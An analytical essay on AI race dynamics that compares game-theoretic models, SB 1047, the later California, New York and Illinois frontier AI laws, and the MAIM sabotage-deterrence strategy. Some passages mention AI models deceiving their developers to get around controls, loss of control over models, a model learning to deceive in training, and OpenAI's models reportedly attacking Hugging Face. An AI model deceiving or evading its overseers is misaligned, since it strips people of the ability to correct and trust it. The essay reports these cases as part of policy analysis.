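The two models give different results for partial rules, partly because Gan's rule binds one of three labs rather than one of two teams, and partly because the models assume different sources of danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful winner protects everybody. In Gan's model every lab adds to the danger while it is racing, so two unrestrained labs leave most of it in place. If danger comes from theft, misuse and escapes as well as from the first very powerful system, Gan's assumption is closer to the truth,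 and a rule that leaves out a major developer has a serious weakness.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research even without a law, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. A rule might help most in this middle range, because it could move companies from racing to restraint, which they would then have reason to maintain.

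In their model, restraint also becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one of them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues instead found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Real AI companies release models every few months and can change their plans, so the newer result is probably a better guide. That result supports rules that let rivals see each other's capabilities. SB 1047 would have sent the yearly assessment of a model's possible harms to the Attorney General and didn't require the developer to publish it.

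*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a race in which companies are unsure whether their rivals are rational. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, but rational companies almost always stop if trust is high. A law that each company expects the others to obey could partly substitute for that trust.

Regulation can also do harm if the danger is small. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly than unsafe ones. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), later work on this model found that punishing all unsafe behavior could leave society worse off in some short races by holding back useful innovation. The case for a rule therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is and whether companies are racing.

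### SB 1047's penalties in the game

To compare the bill with the two-company game, suppose one unit of profit is worth $100 million. A company with a careful rival gains $400 million by being fast. For the example model that cost $278 million to train, the civil penalty for a first violation would be at most about $28 million. That is 0.28 units, but the expected penalty has to exceed 4 units. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $28 million in less than four hours.

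The expected penalty would be even smaller, because the state could collect it only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If one careless release in ten did so, and the Attorney General won half of those cases, the expected penalty would be $1.4 million.

Damages had no cap, so they could have deterred more. With the same one-in-twenty chance of paying, they would need to exceed $8 billion to outweigh a gain of $400 million. A catastrophe could easily cost that much, but a company can't pay more than it has. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have made it harder to hide assets. A court could have held all the companies in a group responsible if they had structured the group to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated the recovery of damages.

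An injunction fits the problem better, because it takes away the lead that made speed worthwhile. Suppose a court stops a fast company until it has done its safety work, so that it ends up with 4 units, the same as a company that has fallen behind. If its rival is careful, a 40 percent chance of such an order cancels the gain from speed. Goldman reported that in July 2024 Senator Wiener described the bill as allowing a lawsuit only after a catastrophe. The final text allowed an injunction without a catastrophe, but the Attorney General would still have had to find out about the violation in time.

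The bill also linked each company's liability to its rivals' behavior, because a court would have compared their safety protocols. If one company improved its protocol, the others would have had a reason to catch up. But if all of them skipped the same test, each could have pointed to the others in its defense.

People may also respond to penalties less than the game assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and immediately paid more, but it raised the chance that the player would lose all their earnings if they won or tied.

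Raising the maximum chance of that loss from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. These findings about opponents and position are exploratory, since the experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, and the participants were individuals playing for a small prize, not companies with legal departments. Still, the experiment suggests that one reckless competitor could make others less careful even when they face a large penalty.

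### Ways around the rule

A company can avoid a rule on large models by building a smaller one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers may try to keep models just below a compute threshold. Developers could, for example, exploit uncertainty about whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data or restart a failed run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that was better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In the game, a company that stays below the threshold can go as fast as it likes without penalty.

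Moving out of California would have been less useful, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained and not by its location. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept its Californian customers would have had a weak claim to exemption. A foreign company with no staff, property or customers in California could have ignored the bill more easily, because the state would have had little to seize.

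Openly released weights, the files that let anyone run a model, create a different problem. If a foreign company released the weights of a dangerous model, people in California could download them, and SB 1047 put no safety duties on ordinary users. A California developer that had spent months on safety work would then be competing with a free model whose maker had done none.

But open release can also weaken the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this, because companies publish late and keep some research secret. Even so, a law that discouraged open release to prevent misuse could give companies more reason to race, since they would have more private discoveries to profit from.

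### Whether the rule would entrench large companies

Critics of SB 1047 argued that it could concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies. Sacks has similarly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow. Large companies have an advantage because some compliance costs don't grow with company size. If audits, tests and lawyers cost $10 million a year, that is 10 percent of the cost of training a $100 million model but 1 percent for a $1 billion model.

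Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He noted that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending. SB 1047's $100 million condition did the same for most startups. This is a fair answer for companies well below such thresholds but less helpful for those just above them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, also told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might train covered models but may lack a large company's legal staff.

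Exemptions also mean that fewer developers share the standard. Any company the law exempts to protect competition can still compete on speed. A legislature has to choose between covering enough developers to weaken the race and sparing those that can't afford to comply.

Several models also imply that having fewer companies could reduce the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though each expects that reaching its goal will leave it worse off. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

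On this view, a rule that pushed out some competitors might make a catastrophe less likely. Supporters of SB 1047 could hardly have advertised this effect, and CAIS would have reason to be uneasy about it, because the *Overview* also warns against leaving the most powerful AI to a few companies. The entrenchment objection is therefore stronger as a worry about prices and concentrated power than as a claim that the rule would make the race more dangerous.

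### Common standards in other industries

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Ford Pinto as an example of competition making a product less safe. Starting with 1977 models, federal rules limited fuel leaks in rear-end crashes, and Ford modified the Pinto to comply. The rules applied to every new car sold in the United States, including the imports that had put Ford under pressure, so no manufacturer could gain an advantage in the American market by leaving out the protection.

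Other cases show that a common standard isn't enough by itself. Volkswagen cheated on the emissions tests that its rivals also had to pass, and certification didn't stop Boeing from making unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX. Commercial flying did become much safer under certification, although better technology also contributed. Common standards seem to reduce corner-cutting most reliably when officials can measure the safeguard itself and block the sale of products that lack it.

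Kahn, a columnist, defends AI regulation by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules. He concedes that large chains probably find it easier to comply. Although the comparison isn't a measurement, it is a reasonable reply to the claim that safety rules must destroy competition. It is less useful for understanding races, because a restaurant that opens a month before its rivals doesn't usually win the whole market.

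Foreign competitors also matter more for AI than for cars, because keeping a dangerous product off the local market protects the public less. An AI system banned from sale in California could still attack a Californian hospital's computers from abroad, whereas a dangerous car sold only in Brazil can't crash in California.

### Safety work and speed

Even if every lab obeyed a rule, much of the race might continue, because labs can do the required safety work without slowing down. Gan tests this by making all three labs devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. The labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent and using less to serve customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common limit on capability research would lower it to about 4 percent.

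The main weakness in the claim that there is no gap is that rules can make a company more careful without slowing it down. The two-company game leaves out this possibility because a company in it is either careful or fast. In reality, a company can pass every required test and then hire more researchers, buy more chips and start training its next model sooner. SB 1047 did not limit any of these.

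A more recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has the same limitation and no penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce risk but wouldn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

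A rule on models can reduce the temptation to skip safety work on the models it covers, which is one important part of a race. To do this, the rule must apply to the main competitors, and officials must be able to discover violations and take away the profit from them. SB 1047's audits and injunctions could have helped, but its fines were too small to matter much. The bill would have had little effect on how quickly companies developed more capable models, and almost none on foreign developers outside its reach or on rivalry between governments.

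## Laws that regulate the developer

SB 1047 attached its duties to individual models. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the policy analyst Dean Ball and his co-author Ramakrishnan argued instead for entity-based regulation, in which duties depend on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that include a company-level test, though all three also kept SB 1047's compute threshold.

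### The case against regulating models or uses

A compute threshold makes most sense if the computation used in training largely determines what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1 weakened that assumption in 2024, because o1 gives better answers when it has more computing power and time. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much somebody spends on running it. A developer can also run hundreds of small models as a team, and each may be far below the threshold.

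AI systems that do research make the threshold even harder to apply. Suppose a covered model discovers a better design for AI systems, and its developer uses that design to train a powerful new model with much less computation. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model is covered because a covered model discovered its design, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed to the design. Legislators in different states might answer these questions differently.

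A law could name the dangerous abilities and apply to any model that has them. But researchers still disagree about how to measure many of these abilities, and companies would have a good reason not to test for them, since finding one would subject them to the law.

Some dangers don't come from a particular model. A developer might guard a secret training method badly, so that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire somebody who sabotages its security systems, or quietly abolish the internal safeguards meant to prevent this. CAIS would class these as organizational risks, and a rule that only required tests of finished models would miss them.

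Ball and Ramakrishnan do not favor regulating uses either. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses also come too late for a model that learns during training to deceive people, and the business that buys the model usually has no way to discover this.

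### A test based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think the list of companies that spend this much will change more slowly than the list of dangerous models, and that legislators without technical training will find it easier to follow.

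They compare AI companies to banks. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so American law places many duties on the bank itself, often depending on its size. Drugs don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators approve them one at a time. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. Banking regulation is a better model than the aircraft certification that Hendrycks recommended in his selection paper, at least for systems that developers keep changing after release.

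Regulating the company also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions made between reports, whether or not it called them releases or updates. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be. The same trigger could lead to a few disclosures or to constant inspection like that of a nuclear plant.

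One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with dangerous work by small firms, and admit they have no very good answer. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, a law limited to the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers of such models. They recommend heavy investment in defenses, because strict rules on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They still think the largest developers need rules of their own, because the most advanced systems pose risks that others don't.

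That is reasonable, but much of Newsom's objection to SB 1047 still applies. A company-level trigger can cover a small model built by a large company, but it doesn't cover small developers. The Arc Institute, whose Evo models helped scientists design working viruses, would almost certainly fall below a $1 billion threshold.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It also recommended third-party assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report's advice.

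The committee presented the bill as a response to a dilemma. Rules based on little evidence may prove useless, but a state that waits for proof may be unprepared when the danger arrives. Requiring companies to disclose what they know is a sensible compromise, because it produces evidence for later rules without first settling how dangerous the models are.

The bill became weaker between July and September 2025. The July version would have protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers, and required developers to report any theft of a model. It would also have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The committee also proposed yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The law that Newsom signed on September 29 has no audits, covers only employees in its new whistleblower protections, and requires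 developers to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them. Wealthy AI developers pushed for significant changes to the bill, according to City & State New York (2025).

### Who the three laws cover

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single regulatory template.

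| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
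| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the revenue threshold by splitting itself up. The 10^26 operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the laws leave open whether to count the computation used to generate training data.

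This is one of the mixed triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered, except that it measures revenue instead of spending. A young company with nothing to sell that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on research would meet the spending test but would not count as large under any of the three laws.

Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. But the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so the laws give the state little way to enforce these duties on smaller ones.

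The revenue test exempts some companies but doesn't extend the laws to any more models. A large developer's safety framework needs to cover only its frontier models, so a small, capable model like o1-mini could still fall outside it. However, the laws omit SB 1047's $100 million cost test. SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $83 million, but all three states' laws count it as a frontier model.

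### What large developers must do

SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework has to describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It also has to cover the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't set a standard for any of these.

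SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. SB 1047 would have gone beyond reporting by barring a company from using a model internally for anything other than training or evaluating it if the risk was unreasonable.

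Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a strict framework is easier to violate than a vague one. A company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore allows a developer to respond to competition by dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

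These laws let each company choose its own level of care, so a rival can still gain an advantage by being less careful. A $1 million fine wouldn't change that in the two-company game, where being fast was worth $400 million to a company with a careful rival.

A more useful clause bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. This directly addresses what CAIS calls safetywashing. The exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith is broad, but a company that knowingly exaggerated its precautions would have trouble using it.

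SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law was already in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but if the attack injured nobody, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report it.

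### New York's new office

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Legislators then won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They did not recover the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

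Unlike California's law, the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers pay its costs. The office has some of the functions of the Frontier Model Division that California legislators cut from SB 1047, but it doesn't accredit auditors or set the compute threshold.

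The state has also launched a $55 million research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the center attracts good researchers, it could matter more than the fines, because people with technical knowledge will be reading what the companies submit.

A large developer must file a statement with the office every two years to operate a frontier model in New York. The statement only has to give names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a license. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day.

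### The return of audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's would have. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls, as SB 1047 would also have required.

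The Illinois audits are weaker in other ways. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. State officials receive only a redacted report, while SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full one. The audit mainly checks whether a company has published the required documents and followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An auditor who finds a serious problem can't stop a release.

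### Which parts of SB 1047 survived

| Part of SB 1047 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | In the 2025 bill, then removed | No |
| Ability to shut models down | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audits | Proposed, then removed | No | Yes |
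| Public computing cluster | A plan, if the state pays for it | No | No |
| Specialist state body | No | Yes | No |
| Checks on customers who rent computing power | No | No | No |

SB 1047's organizational parts generally lasted better than its restrictions on models, with some exceptions. New York's act has no whistleblower clause. The new protections in California and Illinois cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on older, general laws. California's clause is broader in one respect, because it also protects warnings about a frontier developer's smaller models.

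A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a public cluster like CalCompute, but SB 315 does not include one.

Duties to publish or report something mostly survived, whether they concerned a model or the organization, but duties to hold something back or shut it down did not. Audits fall in between, since they produce a report but also let an outsider into the company, and they returned in only one state. The organizational clauses may have lasted mainly because disclosure burdens companies less than a ban on releasing a product, rather than because legislators had come to see organizations as the source of the danger.

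The legislatures of California and New York both passed a ban, so difficulty in drafting one does not explain why it failed. Governor Newsom vetoed California's, and New York's was dropped during negotiations with Governor Hochul. Hochul has since shown interest in another of SB 1047's stricter parts, emergency shutdown. In September 2026 her government was considering shutdown mechanisms for advanced models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

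Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), also sponsored SB 53. SB 53's third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, but this doesn't show that it opposed the bill, because groups often support bills they don't sponsor.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies complied with SB 53 in 2026. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework, but incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, with names removed, are due from January 2027. New York's first summary of incidents is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports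 that New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the state's law takes effect.

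## Measures aimed at competition between companies and between states

A developer can comply with all three state laws and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. To affect the race itself, a policy has to change what a company or country gains by going faster, and it can rarely do that without also restraining rivals. In 2023, CAIS researchers gave such measures only a few paragraphs. Dan Hendrycks returned to them in March 2025 with co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the training-data supplier Scale AI.

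In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend a policy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed all three parts as the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. The strategy is mostly about states, with much less on the race between companies in the same country.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

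The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that let it dominate every other state, perhaps by making their nuclear forces useless.
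2. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. The rivals could stop the project. Frontier AI needs huge data centers that are hard to hide or bury, many developers have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
4. Each state therefore expects others to sabotage any attempt at sole control, and has less reason to make one.

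A state might begin its sabotage with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to build data centers away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

The main trigger they have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM depends on acting first, whereas MAD depends on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

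MAIM would change the situation facing the military leaders in the *Overview*, who gambled on automation to avoid almost certain defeat. If the threat of sabotage worked, a state could hold back and still stop its rival from pulling ahead. Neither side would need to trust the other or sign a treaty. Of CAIS researchers' proposals, MAIM probably best fits their account of races between states.

A government that wanted to avoid sabotage would also need the legal power to inspect its own companies' projects and stop any that might provoke it. SB 1047's injunctions and shutdown requirement were powers of roughly this kind, although California legislators had other dangers in mind.

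### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt the first step. They say AI might improve gradually enough that no country gets far ahead, or the country that is behind might steal the leader's model. A defender of the strategy replied in the comments that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do the research and speed everything up.

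A second dispute is about where to draw the red line, the act that triggers a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them are that a state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, rivals must be able to see the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is. Companies hand over a little more of their AI research to AI with each model, so a rival may never find a moment that justifies an attack. By the time the research is fully automated, there may be very little time left to respond.

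Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that law often relies on vague words such as "reasonable". The comparison offers limited reassurance, because courts decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, and no court has authority over the United States and China.

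States can enforce a clear line only if they can tell when a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though they had been watching China's AI industry for years. A state could also see a threat where there is none and attack chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service.

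Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognize 90 percent of those but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. About two in three alarms would then be false. These numbers are invented, but when the thing to detect is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is partly fair, since states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect, and welcome, wider acceptance of attacks on superintelligence projects, which would make a false alarm more likely to end in a strike.

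The hardest objection to answer seems to be that sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI points out that developers save their progress during training and can go back to an earlier version, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, and both carry on more slowly.

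Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state that stops voluntarily loses its program just as surely as one that is attacked. If so, it might as well continue and hope that any attack fails. Suppose sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage would leave it 10 worse off than stopping. It does better by racing unless sabotage has at least a 91 percent chance of success. If rivals also threatened its ports and power stations, raising that loss from 10 to 100, a 50 percent chance would be enough to deter it.

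MIRI therefore thinks MAIM would have to shift from denial, which makes a project fail, toward punishment, which makes a project not worth attempting. Punishment is much more likely to start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review already left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough, so China might be too afraid to carry out its own threat.

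Hendrycks and Khoja defend a more modest version. They argue that threats could be useful even against a state determined to continue, because it would have to spend money on protecting its data centers and might choose less alarming research methods. They also hope that states that can already hurt each other's projects will prefer inspections to constant spying. They write that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until something more stable replaces it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the compatible point that governments could deliberately increase both visibility and vulnerability. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better hardware and algorithms would probably make such a regime temporary, and that several years of it might produce AI systems trained to favor one country and police its rivals, which could be harder to align.

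Some RAND researchers propose nearly the reverse of mutual vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient so that a country could ride out the transition to human-level AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to race or to bomb its rivals, but nobody knows whether coming second would be survivable.

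### Nonproliferation and the 2023 warning about races

The nonproliferation part of the strategy deals with terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, developers would guard their model weights, and models would have safeguards against helping with weapons. These measures are close to the *Overview*'s chapter on malicious use and to parts of SB 1047. CAIS's director thus included safeguards on individual models even in a document about rivalry between great powers.

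The *Overview*'s recommendation of security strong enough to keep out state attackers is hard to combine with MAIM, which works only if those attackers can get in. Under MAIM, a developer would need defenses that stop criminal gangs but not Chinese or American intelligence agencies, but gangs can learn from spies or buy from them.

The competitiveness part seems to contradict Hendrycks's earlier position more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, because it depends heavily on Taiwan for them, to secure its supply of drones, and to make good use of AI in its armed forces and economy. Two years earlier, Hendrycks had warned of an AI arms race and called for an end to competitive pressures. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM itself as a way to "maintain strategic advantage".

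The strategy has a reasonable defense. Making chips at home differs from trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, and a country that could lose its chip supply in a war over Taiwan has more reason to panic. The strategy also rejects an American project to monopolize superintelligence, arguing that China would see it as a threat and respond. So it accepts ordinary rivalry but tries to prevent a bid for total dominance.

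But the same chips can serve both economic growth and superintelligence. And by MAIM's own logic, as the commenter who defended the strategy against Wildeford and Delaney said, whether a state feels threatened depends on the gap in ability between countries, not the absolute level. Policies that widen an American lead would then make sabotage more likely. The conflict is clearer for military AI, because the *Overview* counts automated warfare as part of the race.

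The two documents identify the same problem but rest on different assumptions about what governments will agree to. The 2023 document mostly proposes cooperation as the remedy for competition, while the 2025 document proposes a balance of threats that might lead to cooperation.

### Who has to agree, and who checks

| Measure | Whose agreement it needs | How anyone would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
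| Threats of sabotage | Nobody's, though clear red lines need talks | Spying, perhaps inspections later | False alarms and escalation |
| Chip export controls | The United States and its main suppliers | Licenses, customs, location checks in chips | Smuggling, and no effect on speed at home |
| Verified international limits | At least the United States and China | Inspections of data centers, location checks | Better algorithms need less computing power |
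| Agreements between companies | The leading developers, and probably Congress | Outside auditors or each other | Antitrust law and foreign developers |
| Public control | One or more governments | Officials own or run the project | A national project can still race against another |

Governments already use chip controls, largely because they don't need China's consent. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in 2026 that three bills on AI chip exports to China were set to go into the Senate's annual defense bill. Congress was still weighing stricter controls in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

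Export controls slow one competitor and not the others. That could help if American companies used the extra time for safety, but they could also just race with a bigger lead, and the controls don't determine which they do. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that stronger controls would improve the US negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty with China.

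Verified limits would restrain both the United States and China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, calls for the two countries to pause training frontier models until alignment research has made enough progress, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium as a standalone strategy because they see no way to verify or enforce it.

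MIRI would instead move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which are much easier to see than automated research. States could then enforce a halt with the threats that MAIM reserves for the last stage. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, perhaps for a long time. Both sides think an agreement needs force behind it, but they disagree about how much AI development it is worth preventing in order to have a line that inspectors can see.

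Public control would remove the companies' own reasons to compete, at least if it took the form of the joint multinational project that the *Overview* suggested. The version discussed in Washington in 2026 was much smaller. Senior officials had reportedly talked about the government taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and Sam Altman had floated the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A stake could give the government influence over a company's safety practices, and would also give it a financial interest in that company beating its competitors.

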